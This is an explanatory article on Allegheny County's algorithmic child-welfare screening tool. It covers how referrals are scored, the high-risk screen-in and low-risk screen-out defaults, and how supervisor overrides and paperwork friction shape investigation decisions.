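# Mandatory screen-in cutoffs and supervisor overrides in child welfare risk scoring

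## How reports of child maltreatment are screened and scored

Child protection agencies in the United States receive millions of reports of suspected abuse and neglect, called referrals, every year and follow up on fewer than half of them. An agency "screens in" a referral when it responds with an investigation or an alternative response, and "screens out" a referral when it closes the matter without either. In federal fiscal year 2024, agencies received 4.365 million referrals and screened in 47.1% of them, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a summary of the federal statistics.

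Some agencies use a statistical model to score each referral for risk. Some of them also set a cutoff score, at or above which an investigation opens by default unless a supervisor agrees to decline it. The best documented rule of this kind is in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. The county's model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), has scored referrals from 1 to 20 since August 2016. The county still uses it in 2026, and the Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it in the present tense.

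### Abuse reports and neglect reports

Pennsylvania law divides referrals into two classes. A Child Protective Services (CPS) referral alleges abuse, including physical and sexual abuse. Under section 6368 of the state's protective services law, the county agency must begin an investigation immediately and see the child (Justia, *2023 Pennsylvania Consolidated & Unconsolidated Statutes*, 2023). A General Protective Services (GPS) referral concerns a risk of harm that falls short of the legal definition of abuse. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), the Stanford evaluation that the county commissioned, gives neglect, truancy and parents' substance use as examples. The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *General Protective Services* also lists homelessness, poor supervision and a family's inability to provide basic necessities among the conditions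 that can qualify. The county may investigate a GPS referral or screen it out, so these are the referrals where a score can change the decision.

A CPS investigation ends in a finding on whether abuse occurred, and that finding can put a person on ChildLine, the state's registry of perpetrators. A GPS investigation cannot put anyone on the registry, but the county can open a case on the family after either kind of investigation.

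A state bulletin limits the county's freedom over GPS referrals. Since October 3, 2020, it has governed which referrals count as GPS, how quickly counties must respond and how they may screen referrals out, according to the Pennsylvania Department of Human Services' *2022 Pennsylvania Child Protective Services Report* (2023).

Most of the hotline's work is GPS. The county received 15,768 referrals in 2017, of which 11,751 were GPS, by the count in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). That comes to about 75%. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince put the GPS share for the same year at 79%, a gap that may come from a difference in what each counted. (Anyone who consults the county's FAQ should also know that one footnote gives CPS referrals as the ones the tool is for. This must be a slip for GPS, because the same footnote adds that the county immediately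 investigates any allegation meeting the CPS criteria.)

### From the phone call to the decision

A teacher might call about a seven-year-old who keeps arriving at school hungry and in dirty clothes, and who has a two-year-old brother at home. The call goes either to the state hotline, which forwards the details, or straight to Allegheny County's staff, as *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) describes. Callers to the county may remain anonymous, according to its hotline page, *Report child abuse & neglect*.

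A call screener at the county then takes over, as the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes in its 2024 paper, *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*. The screener records the incident, the allegations, the children, the alleged perpetrator and anyone else involved, checks these details with the caller and against official records, and adds any household members the caller left out. The screener then looks up the names in the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from many public services. Before 2016, screeners were already searching court, criminal justice and public assistance records and speaking to schools and doctors, and the score was added to these checks.

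Once the details are in the case management system, staff can produce the score with one click, and they must do so before they finalize a decision. A typical referral takes 30 to 60 minutes to process, according to the department's 2019 FAQ. As of April 2019, the county had 23 call screener positions, with as few as four people working on a weekend evening and as many as fifteen on a weekday afternoon.

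Screeners have departed from that order at least once. In late 2017, when they were short of staff and facing more calls than usual, they began sorting referrals into piles (serious, possibly serious, likely not serious) based on the allegation alone. Some referrals in the last pile turned out a week or two later to have high scores. Frontline managers had not reported the problem, and the county had no monitoring to catch it. The county said it was lucky to notice. It then added staff support and began tracking how long each referral waits for a score.

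The county runs the model only when it has more than basic demographic data on at least one person involved in a referral, and as of April 2017 about 10% of incoming referrals had no score. In the first months, until the end of November 2016, a stricter rule required the system to recognize a child on the referral from earlier county records, which excluded many newborns whose parents had long histories with the agency. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince therefore left August through November 2016 out of their analysis.

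The screener recommends an outcome and a supervisor decides. For the teacher's call, the supervisor can screen the referral out, screen it in, or first order a field screen, in which a worker visits the home to find out whether an investigation is warranted. Every field screen ends with the referral screened in or out. The policy that accompanied the tool's full launch in December 2016 required a visit to any household with a child under four, unless the referral was already headed for investigation. This rule would apply to the teacher's call because the brother is two. The age limit had previously been seven. The policy also required a visit for children schooled at home or online, and for families with four or more referrals in two years and no investigation.

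If the score meets the cutoff rule, the screener sees a notice in place of a number, and the default becomes an investigation.

### What an investigation means for a family

A family may never learn about a referral that the county screens out. A similar tool is in use in Colorado, and *Better Together?* (2025) describes families there who get no contact and often do not know that anyone reported them.

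An investigation can take up to 60 days, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *A Parent's Handbook* (2022). A caseworker interviews everyone living in the household, including children, and speaks to medical, educational and other service providers. The caseworker must determine whether maltreatment occurred, whether the children are safe or at risk, and whether the county should offer the family formal services.

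If the county decides that it must work with the family, it "accepts the family for service", meaning it opens a case or connects the family to an existing one. Parents can appeal that decision. They can also refuse the services, but according to the handbook they are responsible for the result. If the county thinks a child cannot live safely at home, it can place the child with relatives, a foster family or, less often, a group home. A judge must hold a hearing within 72 hours of a removal. If a child under court supervision stays out of the home for 12 months, the court can release the county from its duty to work toward the child's return.

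Under Version 1 of the tool, used from August 2016 through November 2018, the county accepted for service about 39% of the GPS referrals it investigated. In about 9% of investigated referrals, at least one child left home within 90 days. Roughly six in ten investigations ended without an open case, after the caseworker had questioned the children and called their school.

The investigators do not see the score, and neither do the courts.

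### What the score predicts

The current model estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years of the referral. Version 1 had two models. One predicted removal if the county screened in the referral, and the other predicted a new referral if the county screened it out. The screener saw whichever score was higher. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain why the developers dropped the second model in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the method report for Version 2. High re-referral scores could come from custody disputes or other situations in which people keep calling about the same issue. These scores were also less closely linked to serious abuse and neglect, and referral is the stage at which Black families are most over-represented. Version 2 replaced Version 1 at the end of 2018, and the county's 2024 paper labels scores from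 July 2019 onward as Version 3. Versions 2 and 3 predict only removal.

To build Version 2, Vaithianathan and colleagues started with 82,211 child-referrals (one child on one referral) from April 2010 through July 2014. They kept the 45,801 that the county had screened in and attached 451 variables to each. They fitted several kinds of model to about 70% of these records and tested them on the rest. They chose LASSO, a form of regression that sets the weights of weak predictors to zero, which left 126 variables in the model. Two more complex methods performed about as well, but LASSO's list of weights is easier to install and debug.

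The variables come from child welfare, county jail, juvenile probation, behavioral health and birth records. They include the number of referrals naming the child in the past 90 days, the months a parent spent in the county jail over the past three years, whether Medicaid paid for the child's delivery, and whether the mother smoked before the pregnancy. Version 2 dropped the public benefits records used in Version 1 because the data feeds had changed. It also added the current allegation because the screening staff requested it. Race is not a variable, although several of the variables correlate with it.

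The model estimates a probability p for each child, but the screener sees a score based on how that estimate ranks. If F(p) is the share of child-referrals with an estimate no higher than p, the score is 20 × F(p), rounded up to a whole number. An estimate at the 87th percentile gives 17.4, which becomes 18. Each score therefore covers a twentieth of the child-referrals, and a 20 means the top 5%, regardless of the actual probability in that group. Among children who scored 20 in the test data, courts placed about 55% outside the home within two years, which is the event the model predicts.

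A referral with several children takes the score of its highest-scoring child, so the scores divide children, but not referrals, into equal twentieths. In the method report's example from Version 1, an older child scores 12 for removal and 15 for re-referral, and a younger child scores 7 and 11. The screener would see 15. Later versions use only removal scores, and on those alone, this family would score 12.

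One measure of overall accuracy is how often a model ranks a randomly chosen child whom a court later removed from home above a randomly chosen child who stayed home. The Version 2 model does this about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The developers first reported 77% to 78% for Version 1, but that was too high because siblings could appear in both the training and test data. The county's corrected figure for Version 1 is 70%.

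The developers trained the Version 2 model only on referrals the county had investigated, so its estimates for families that staff would ordinarily have screened out are extrapolated from families they screened in. The model's target, removal, is an action officials take and only a stand-in for harm to a child. The county's current web page nevertheless describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years".

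The county argues that removal is reasonably independent of the agency because a judge orders it after hearing from lawyers on all sides. That seems only partly right, since the agency's caseworkers supply much of what the judge hears. Vaithianathan and colleagues accept this concern and checked the score against outside data by linking the referrals to records from the children's hospital that most families in the county use. The odds of a hospital visit for injury were 1.73 times as high after a referral that met the Version 2 cutoff rule as after other referrals, and the odds of a visit for an injury classed as abusive were 1.46 times as high. For cancer, which the score should not predict, the ratio was 1.23, statistically indistinguishable from no difference. The score is therefore associated with some real danger to children, but much less strongly than with removal.

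### Why the county wanted a score

Before August 2016, staff had to search the records by hand, and the county had no standard way to weigh what they found. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that the administrative data has hundreds of elements, more than a worker could use systematically on each call. Erin Dalton, the director of the county's human services department, has argued that nobody should have to make 14,000 to 16,000 screening decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information" (quoted in the National Criminal Justice Association's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*).

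The county sought proposals in 2014 and hired a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. The researchers applied their model to past referrals and found that staff had screened out about one in four of the highest-risk cases (27%, according to an older version of the county's page) and screened in 48% of the lowest-risk ones. The county wanted to miss fewer children in danger, spare families investigations that were unlikely to find anything, and get more consistent decisions from its screeners.

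"Highest-risk" here refers to the model's own scores, so the one-in-four figure alone shows only that staff decisions differed from those scores. The children's later outcomes are better evidence. According to the department's FAQ, among referrals that staff had screened in, only 1% of the lowest-risk referrals led to a placement within two years, while half of the highest-risk children were placed in that time. This is a strong case that the county was investigating many families it could have left alone.

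The evidence that staff wrongly screen out referrals is weaker. Of the highest-risk children whose referrals staff had screened out, nine in ten were referred again within two years. But the developers later dropped re-referral as an outcome in the model, partly because people can call repeatedly about a custody dispute.

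## Where the cutoff sits and which families it catches

A score doesn't require any action by itself, so in 2016 the county added the cutoff rule for the highest scores. Since late 2018, a second rule has made screening out the default for some referrals with low scores. Most referrals fall between these two ranges and have no default.

### The rule, version by version

| In force | Investigation by default | Screen-out by default |
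|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to November 2018 (Version 1) | At least one child has a removal score of 18 or more | No rule |
| From November 29, 2018 (Version 2) | The highest score is 18 or more, and at least one child is under 16 | The highest score is 10 or less, and every child is 12 or older |
| From October 26, 2019 | Unchanged | The highest score is 12 or less, and every child is 7 or older |

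Version 1 showed the screener the higher of a family's removal and re-referral scores, but only the removal score (the county calls it the placement score) counted toward the cutoff. The screener would therefore see a 20 and no flag for a family that scored 12 for removal and 20 for re-referral, but an 18 and a flag for a family that scored 18 for removal and 9 for re-referral. Version 2 ended this mismatch by dropping the re-referral model.

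The date of the change comes from Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's second evaluation of the tool, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023). Allegheny County dates the rollout to December 2018 on its research page. The evaluators mention fixes to the tool in the first few weeks, which may explain the difference.

The sources also differ by a year on the age condition. Vaithianathan and colleagues define it as a child "age 16 years or younger", but in the same table they give the wording of the on-screen notice as "Children Under Age 16 on Referral". Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince write "age 16 or under". The Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote "younger than 16" in its 2019 FAQ, and the department's 2024 paper has the same limit. Under 16 is the better reading, since it is the county's own and matches what the screener sees. The choice matters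 only when the youngest child on the referral is exactly 16. (There is no such conflict over the score. Some documents have "greater than 17" and others "18 or higher", which come to the same thing because scores are whole numbers.)

The high score and the age under 16 can come from different children. Suppose a 17-year-old scores 19 and lives with an eight-year-old brother who scores 3. The referral meets the rule because the 17-year-old's score is high enough and the brother is under 16. If the 17-year-old were the only child, the screener would still see the score of 19, but the county's policy would make no recommendation.

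The low-risk rule is stricter. It applies only if every child is old enough and the highest score in the family is low, so one toddler or one child with a middling score excludes the whole referral. Both rules therefore favor investigation when the children on a referral differ. Vaithianathan and colleagues estimated that the low-risk rule, as first written, covered 4% of all referrals, compared with 24% for the high-risk rule. The remaining 72% had no default.

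The county approved a wider low-risk rule in late August 2019 and built it into the software that October. Over roughly the next year, 8.7% of the children in GPS cases came under it, according to Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince. That suggests the rule's reach grew, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the 4% is a share of referrals and the 8.7% is a share of children.

### Why the line is at 18

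The department said it set the Version 1 cutoff to capture as many as possible of the children at heightened risk of a fatal or near-fatal injury from abuse. The county calls these injuries Act 33 events, after the Pennsylvania law under which such cases are reviewed.

This aim helps explain why the cutoff depended on the removal score alone. Vaithianathan and colleagues report that when they compared scores with children's hospital visits for injuries, the re-referral scores added no information beyond the removal scores.

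The developers also checked the Version 2 score against deaths and near-deaths, counting only events more than 50 days after the referral. For the model the county adopted, each additional point was associated with 0.074 more events per 1,000 (95% confidence interval 0.040 to 0.108). The association is statistically significant, but a ten-point difference in score corresponds to less than one additional death or near-death per 1,000. Almost all the children the rule catches would never have suffered a fatal or near-fatal injury, whether or not anyone investigated.

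The stated aim also doesn't explain why the cutoff is 18. A cutoff of 1 would capture more of these children, since it would capture every child with a score. Something else must have kept the cutoff higher, presumably the number of investigations the county could carry out or was willing to impose on families. Version 2 kept the cutoff at 18 even though it used a new model. Because the score is a rank, a cutoff of 18 selects about the same share of children under any model, however dangerous or safe their homes are.

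Removals give a fuller picture of what the cutoff separates. Vaithianathan and colleagues applied the Version 2 rule (with the age limit at 16 or younger) to past referrals that they had kept out of the model's training data, all of which the county had investigated:

- The rule flagged 23.8% of the referrals.
- Among the flagged referrals, 47.6% had a child placed outside the home within two years.
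- The flagged referrals made up 53.7% of all referrals that ended in a placement.

These figures imply that about 13% of the referrals below the cutoff also ended in a placement. So the cutoff does separate two quite different groups, at nearly four times the rate of removal. It also misses almost half of the referrals that led to one, and slightly more than half of the referrals it catches did not. (The report's running text gives 25%, 43% and 55% for the same three quantities. The figures above are from its table.)

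The original low-risk rule worked as intended in the same test. Of the referrals that met it, 7.6% ended in a placement, and these made up only 1.5% of all referrals that ended in a placement.

### From 15% of children to a quarter of referrals

Scores of 18, 19 and 20 cover 15% of children, but the mandatory screen-in rule applies to about a quarter of referrals, mainly because a referral takes the score of its highest-scoring child.

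A child picked at random has an 85% chance of scoring below 18. If the scores of siblings were independent of each other, the chance that a referral with n children contains at least one score of 18 or more would be 1 − 0.85ⁿ:

| Children on the referral | Chance of at least one score of 18 or more, if independent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 5 | 56% |

Siblings' scores are not independent, because siblings usually share a parent whose jail and behavioral health records enter every child's score. The model also uses records of the other children on the referral, so one sibling's months on juvenile probation can count in another's score. If siblings always scored alike, a family's chance of reaching the cutoff would be 15% whatever its size. The true figure for a family with several children lies between 15% and the figure in the table. The age condition then excludes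 referrals on which every child is 16 or 17.

The observed 24% of referrals fits this arithmetic, but estimating how closely siblings' scores are correlated would also require knowing the mix of family sizes.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince report a slightly higher share for 2019 to 2020, but they used a different unit. They grouped referrals less than about two weeks apart into an "episode" and counted each child once per episode. More than 95% of episodes contained a single referral. Of 20,114 child episodes in GPS cases from late October 2019 to early October 2020, 5,113 (25.4%) met the high-risk rule. About 6% of these child episodes had no score category, and excluding them raises the share to 27%.

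Counting children in this way gives more weight to large families. When one child of three scores 18, all three count as flagged. If 15% of children still scored 18 or more themselves, about four in ten flagged child episodes involved a child whose own score was below the cutoff. That estimate is probably too high, because scores had drifted upward by then. When the evaluators applied the same model to children reported between January 2015 and July 2016, before the county had any tool, only 22.0% met the rule.

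The cutoff selects children whose estimated risk would have put them in the top 15% of an older reference group, rather than the riskiest 15% of children reported this year. For Version 2, that group came from referrals made between 2010 and 2014. If families now reported to the hotline have longer records than families in that period did, the rule flags more of them without anyone at the county deciding that it should.

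### Who chose the maximum

*The Devil is in the Details*, the American Civil Liberties Union's 2023 audit of the tool, argues that decisions like these are policy even when developers treat them as technical. The auditors worked from data the county gave them, including the 2010 to 2014 records, the weights of several versions of the model and three months of live scores from early 2021. They cite a footnote in the Version 1 method report where the developers called one of their thresholds for choosing variables "rather arbitrary". They also note that a 2018 research paper on the tool described the division into twentieths as "not a principled decision". Vaithianathan and colleagues refer to that paper as their own.

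The ACLU's example of "risky by association" is a family with three children, aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18. Someone has called about the five-year-old. The county could show the screener all three scores, only the five-year-old's score, the family's highest score, or a label instead of a number. Under the current rule, the screener sees the high-risk label. The model's estimates are the same in every case, but the family looks safe if the screener sees only the 5, while the high-risk label makes an investigation the default. The ACLU also found that switching from individual to household scores raises scores for all families, and more so for Black households.

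The audit also criticizes how the developers measured accuracy. They mostly reported it child by child, while the screener gets one result for the whole household. When the auditors measured the tool in ways closer to its actual use, some results were worse, with more false positives and a less accurate ranking of families. This criticism of the headline accuracy figure is fair, but it is less fair to the Version 2 report as a whole, because the report's cutoff test, described above, counts referrals rather than individual children.

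The county has not answered the audit directly. The ACLU asked it for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when the paper came out. The ACLU of Florida adds that the tool's designers did not respond either. The county's position therefore has to come from its other documents. In the 2024 paper, the department describes the policies around the score as "driven by leadership" and shaped by frontline staff and its own data analysis. The Version 2 method report sets out the cutoff and the use of the highest score under the heading "Policy". The 2019 FAQ lists six community meetings about the project. Three were open meetings to which the county invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the ACLU.

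The county called the cutoff a policy and published it, so the charge that it passed the cutoff off as a technical matter seems overstated. But the county has not argued, at least in these documents, for why the cutoff should be 18 and not 19, or why one high-scoring child should be enough to trigger it.

There is a reasonable case for using the maximum score, and part of it appears in the audit. County staff had to assess every child on a referral even before the tool existed, and the county's documentation calls the choice of which child to label the alleged victim "somewhat arbitrary". Using only the alleged victim's score would make the default depend on that label. An investigation also covers the whole household, so the county needs a single answer for each referral, and an average across siblings could hide the danger to one child. But the maximum makes a large family more likely to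 face an investigation than a small one with similar children. The county could have corrected for that, for example by ranking whole referrals against each other so that the top 15% met the cutoff. Whether it should have depends on how to weigh a missed child against an unneeded investigation, which can't be determined from the model.

### A 15-year-old with a long record

The rule is hardest to judge in a case like this one. A school reports that a 15-year-old boy has missed three weeks of class and is always arguing with his mother. The caller doesn't allege abuse or neglect. But the boy has been the subject of referrals since he was small, he spent part of last year in foster care, and he has been on juvenile probation.

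Version 2 takes the new allegation into account, with variables for truancy and for conflict between parent and child. It also includes many variables about the boy's past, such as his referrals over the last year and a half, his recent time in placement, any history of juvenile probation, and the number of earlier referrals with particular kinds of allegation. A boy with this record could easily score 18 or more on a report that would look minor if it came from a family unknown to the county.

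The department acknowledged in its 2019 FAQ that many of the children the rule flags are older, and that the allegations about them "do not feel like abuse/neglect" to the screening staff. It gave this as one reason supervisors so often decline to investigate flagged referrals.

Hospital records are still a reason to take his score seriously. In the county's check of Version 1, 0.65% of children with a removal score of 20 had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03% of children who scored 1. Under Version 2, the odds of a suicide-related visit were 1.71 times as high after a referral that met the high-risk rule as after other referrals. These comparisons do not adjust for age, and teenagers are more likely than toddlers to harm themselves, so part of the difference may come from how many teenagers score high. Even so, a screener who heard only about truancy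 could not see this risk.

Even when a high score correctly identifies a young person as being in danger, the investigation it triggers by default may not be the right response. A caseworker would come to find out whether someone had mistreated him, when the trouble may be his own mental health or the lasting effects of what happened years ago. The department came close to conceding this when it suggested that the county find a way to divert such young people from the child protection system to services that fit their needs better.

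The ACLU objects to any use of his history. It especially objects to variables that record whether a person has *ever* been in jail or on juvenile probation, since nothing a family does later can change them. When the auditors retrained the model without the juvenile probation data, its ranking accuracy fell only from 73.9% to 73.7%, but the share of families with a juvenile probation history who got the high-risk label fell by more than 10%. The ACLU concludes that the county could drop the data with almost no loss of accuracy. That may be right, but only a minority of households have any juvenile probation history, and a measure averaged over all children can hide a real loss of accuracy for that minority.

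Some of the boy's record may expire. According to the FAQ, the model loses access to a report once the authorities expunge it, which they do after one year and 120 days if investigators found no basis for it, and after at least five years and 120 days if they did. But Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince report that since January 2015 the county has kept information on referrals that the statewide database expunges, partly for use in future risk assessments. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and for a boy with many old, unproven reports, whether the model can still use them could determine whether he meets the cutoff.

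If a 15-year-old boy is the only child on a referral, the screen-in default stops applying on the day he turns 16, even if his record and score haven't changed. It still applies if he has a ten-year-old sister at home.

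## What "mandatory" means and what supervisor approval adds

A supervisor can decline to investigate the 15-year-old boy with the long record, even if his score is 20. Under Version 1, the county called a referral like his a "mandatory screen-in". The Allegheny County Department of Human Services kept the phrase in quotation marks in its 2019 FAQ and explained in a footnote that it did so because supervisors may override the score. Version 2 renamed the rule the "high-risk protocol", which describes it better, but supervisors had the same power under both versions.

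The rule is sometimes still described as binding, even though its old name has been dropped. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), two of whom helped build the tool, explain that supervisors make the final decision and may override the default. Yet their conclusion contrasts the tool with algorithms that come "without a binding default recommendation". A default that a supervisor can override isn't binding, but it can still influence the decision. How much it does depends on what the supervisor has to do to override it.

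### From information to mandate

An agency can tie a score to a decision loosely or tightly. The table runs from the loosest kind of rule to the tightest.

| Kind of rule | What it takes to decide otherwise | Where Allegheny County uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Nothing. The worker sees a score and no suggested decision | Scored GPS referrals that meet neither protocol (under Version 1, all those not flagged) |
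| Recommendation | Nothing, though the worker knowingly goes against advice | No clear example |
| Default | Someone must change a decision the software has already filled in | The low-risk protocol, since November 2018 |
| Default with written reasons and a second person's approval | A supervisor must change the decision and explain why in writing | "Mandatory screen-in" in Version 1, "high-risk protocol" since then |
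| Mandate | Nobody at the agency may decide otherwise | CPS referrals, under state law |

A default is a choice already entered in the system that takes effect unless someone changes it, whereas a recommendation still requires the worker to choose. In its 2024 paper, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes both protocols as presetting the decision in the screening software, so both are defaults.

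Investigation is mandatory only for CPS referrals, a category that depends on the allegation. Staff generate a score for these referrals too, but it plays no part in the decision. In the data that Rittenhouse and colleagues used, the county investigated 99.7% of 13,925 CPS referrals, which they describe as 100%. The county has never required an investigation because of a score from any version of the AFST.

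These distinctions also limit what one county can learn from another's results. Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that a randomized trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, tested access to a score, while their study covers a score combined with a default.

### How a supervisor screens out a flagged referral

In the earlier example of the boy's school, when the call screener runs the tool, the high-risk notice appears with "screen in" already selected. The notice doesn't show whether the score was 18 or 20, or which records produced it.

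The screener can still recommend screening the referral out. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors at the county's hotline. They report that the supervisor receives a case report with the allegation, the tool's output and the screener's recommendation, and can agree or disagree with either the screener or the tool. A supervisor who thinks the report has too little information can send it back and have the screener call the school again.

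The formal decision is the supervisor's alone, according to the department's FAQ. But *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Workload*, an undated manuscript anonymized for peer review, describes screeners and supervisors as often deciding jointly in practice. Although the manuscript doesn't name the county, the rules it describes are those of the AFST, and it cites Allegheny County's documentation as the agency's own.

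If the supervisor agrees to investigate the boy, no one has to justify the decision. To screen him out, the supervisor must change the preset decision and write a justification in a free-text field, and the override goes on record. The department says it reviews overrides, and its child welfare leaders have received monthly quality reports on the tool since it launched. Workers told Kawakami and colleagues about monthly meetings in which an internal analytics team discusses how often they override the rule.

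Supervisor approval adds less to this procedure than it seems to, because a supervisor approves the decision on every GPS referral, whether or not the tool flags it. The high-risk rule adds a default decision to investigate, a written explanation and an entry in the monthly count, but no additional reviewer. Approval is a check on the screener. A supervisor who disagrees with a screener's recommendation to investigate can apparently override the default without anyone else's consent, and that decision is checked only afterward.

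Supervisors also give written reasons for declining to investigate a flagged family, but not for accepting the default against their own judgment. A review of those reasons could therefore find careless refusals but would miss careless agreement.

### An older version of the same arrangement

Workers needed supervisor approval to override some risk tools before the AFST existed. Structured Decision Making (SDM) is a family of checklists that workers fill in by hand, and about two thirds of states use some version of its risk tool, according to the department's 2024 paper. A worker who disagrees with an SDM result can ask a supervisor to approve a discretionary override. Allegheny County had no assessment tool before 2016, so its staff were introduced to the score and the override procedure at the same time.

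SDM workers can avoid the approval requirement more easily than AFST screeners can, though the two requirements look similar. The SDM result depends on the worker's own answers, and the department notes that some of the questions are subjective. A worker who wants a lower rating can answer one of those questions differently, without needing an override. The AFST calculates its score from administrative records, and screeners cannot edit that score.

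Screeners can move the score through the allegation categories they choose and the people they add to the referral. One worker told Kawakami and colleagues about holding back when entering allegations that might raise the score unfairly. Others ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what difference that person made, which the researchers describe as a way of learning how the tool worked. The county deliberately told staff little about the model because its designers worried that workers would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. The high-risk rule gives workers a motive to do so, because a referral that scores 17 needs no written justification.

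### Does the low-risk default need the same approval?

Published accounts disagree on when staff need supervisor approval. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that staff need explicit supervisor approval to screen out a high-risk referral but not to screen in a low-risk one. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) gives the same account, but it is probably not independent confirmation, because it is a blog post that refers readers to an earlier draft of the Rittenhouse paper for a fuller description of the process.

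By contrast, the county department's 2019 FAQ states that low-risk referrals "have to be overridden to be screened in". According to the 2024 paper, intake supervisors have discretion to override both the high-risk screen-in default and the low-risk screen-out default. The workload manuscript adds that they must complete override documentation to do so in either case, even though the on-screen notice for low-risk referrals reads only "recommended screen out".

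The supervisor decides every GPS referral, which resolves most of the conflict. A screener alone can't open an investigation of a low-risk family, so Rittenhouse and colleagues must mean that no special approval is needed beyond the ordinary one. Nothing in the county's documents contradicts that reading.

It is less clear whether a supervisor who overrides the low-risk protocol must also write a reason. The workload manuscript implies so, but the FAQ mentions written justification only for the high-risk rule and calls the low-risk rule "similar" without elaborating. The best reading is that the low-risk protocol is a real default, which a supervisor can reverse during the usual sign-off, perhaps with a short note. If so, overriding the tool to investigate a family is easier than overriding it to leave one alone, and the procedure favors investigation, as the age conditions in the two rules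 already do.

### What friction does to a decision

A small model helps show when the extra steps matter. Suppose a supervisor believes a family needs action from the agency with probability q. An investigation brings a benefit B if action is needed. Whether or not it is needed, investigating imposes a burden C, which includes the caseworker's time and the intrusion on the family. Investigating is therefore worth qB − C more than screening out, and a supervisor who faces no friction investigates when qB − C ≥ 0.

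Now suppose that overriding the default costs the supervisor k, in writing time, awkward questions or anything else unpleasant. The supervisor investigates when

qB − C ≥ −k, which is the same as q ≥ (C − k)/B.

If B = 10 and C = 4, values chosen for illustration, the threshold is 0.40 without friction and 0.30 when k = 1. A supervisor who puts the boy's chance of needing help at 0.35 would screen him out without friction but investigates when k = 1. A supervisor who puts it at 0.10 screens him out in both cases, because a needless investigation still looks worse than some paperwork. Friction changes only the decisions between 0.30 and 0.40, and that band widens as k grows. At k = 4 the threshold reaches zero, so the supervisor never overrides and the default is in effect mandatory.

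Whether the change is an improvement depends on how accurate the supervisor's estimate is. If q is right, every decision that friction changes is a mistake, though a small one. At a q of 0.35, the investigation does 0.5 more harm than good. But if supervisors consistently underestimate the danger by 0.10, a friction of 1 exactly cancels their error. The department seems to believe something like this. It wrote in 2019 that the field had focused almost exclusively on the allegation, and that its work to give more weight to "latent risk" was just beginning. In the boy's case, the allegation is truancy and the latent risk is in his record. Friction is a sensible remedy if supervisors tend to underestimate danger, but it is harmful if their errors go in both directions or if the flag is wrong.

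Recommending that the supervisor screen out a flagged referral also takes effort, because the screener has to build a case against the notice on the screen. Let a be this effort and s the chance that the supervisor agrees. A screener who weighs the family's interests as above will recommend screening out only if s(C − qB) is greater than a. With a = 1 and a supervisor who is certain to agree, the screener does so when q is below 0.30. If the screener expects agreement only half the time, q must be below 0.20. Some referrals will then reach the supervisor with a recommendation to investigate that the screener doesn't believe in, even if the supervisor would have agreed to screen them out. The supervisor can still catch these, but hasn't spoken to the caller as the screener has.

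### The published theory

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, develop a general theory of decisions in which rejecting advice has a downside for the decision-maker. Their examples are a judge who hesitates to release a defendant against an algorithm's advice and a doctor who orders a test because the algorithm suggested one. The decision-maker chooses between a safe action and a risky one, which in child welfare correspond to investigating a report and screening it out.

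Their basic threshold matches the one above. If a needless investigation carries a loss of c₁ and missing a child in danger carries a loss of c₂, the decision-maker should investigate when the chance of danger exceeds c₁/(c₁ + c₂). With B = 10 and C = 4, c₁ is 4 and c₂ is B − C = 6 (the benefit forgone minus the burden avoided), so the threshold is again 0.40.

McLaughlin and Spiess add a penalty, Δ, that applies only when the decision-maker goes against the advice and turns out to be wrong. The threshold becomes c₁/(c₁ + c₂ + Δ), and Δ must be about 3.3 to lower it to 0.30. This penalty describes blame well, because a supervisor who screens out a flagged child will face hard questions if the child is later hurt and probably none otherwise. Paperwork is a different kind of friction because it comes with every override, including the easy ones.

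Enough paperwork stops all overrides, but even unlimited blame doesn't, because a supervisor who is certain that a child is safe doesn't expect to be blamed. Long forms are therefore a poor way to limit overrides if an agency wants supervisors to keep declining the obvious cases.

The theory also separates two effects that are easy to confuse. A flag gives the supervisor information, which ought to change the decision, and it makes one option more costly to choose, which is a different matter. McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate this with an example in which the worker and the algorithm each hold an independent signal between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely, and there is danger when the two signals add up to 1 or more. The algorithm advises the safe action when its own signal is above one half. Putting the numbers used here into their example gives the following shares of flagged cases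 that the worker would screen out:

| How the worker treats the flag | Flagged cases screened out |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 40% |
| Uses it as information only | 20% |
| Uses it as information and faces a friction of k = 1 | 15% |

In this invented case, most of the change comes from information (workers learn something) and a little comes from friction (workers avoid a hassle). But someone who saw only the final override rate of 15% couldn't tell how much each contributed. The same problem affects any real override rate.

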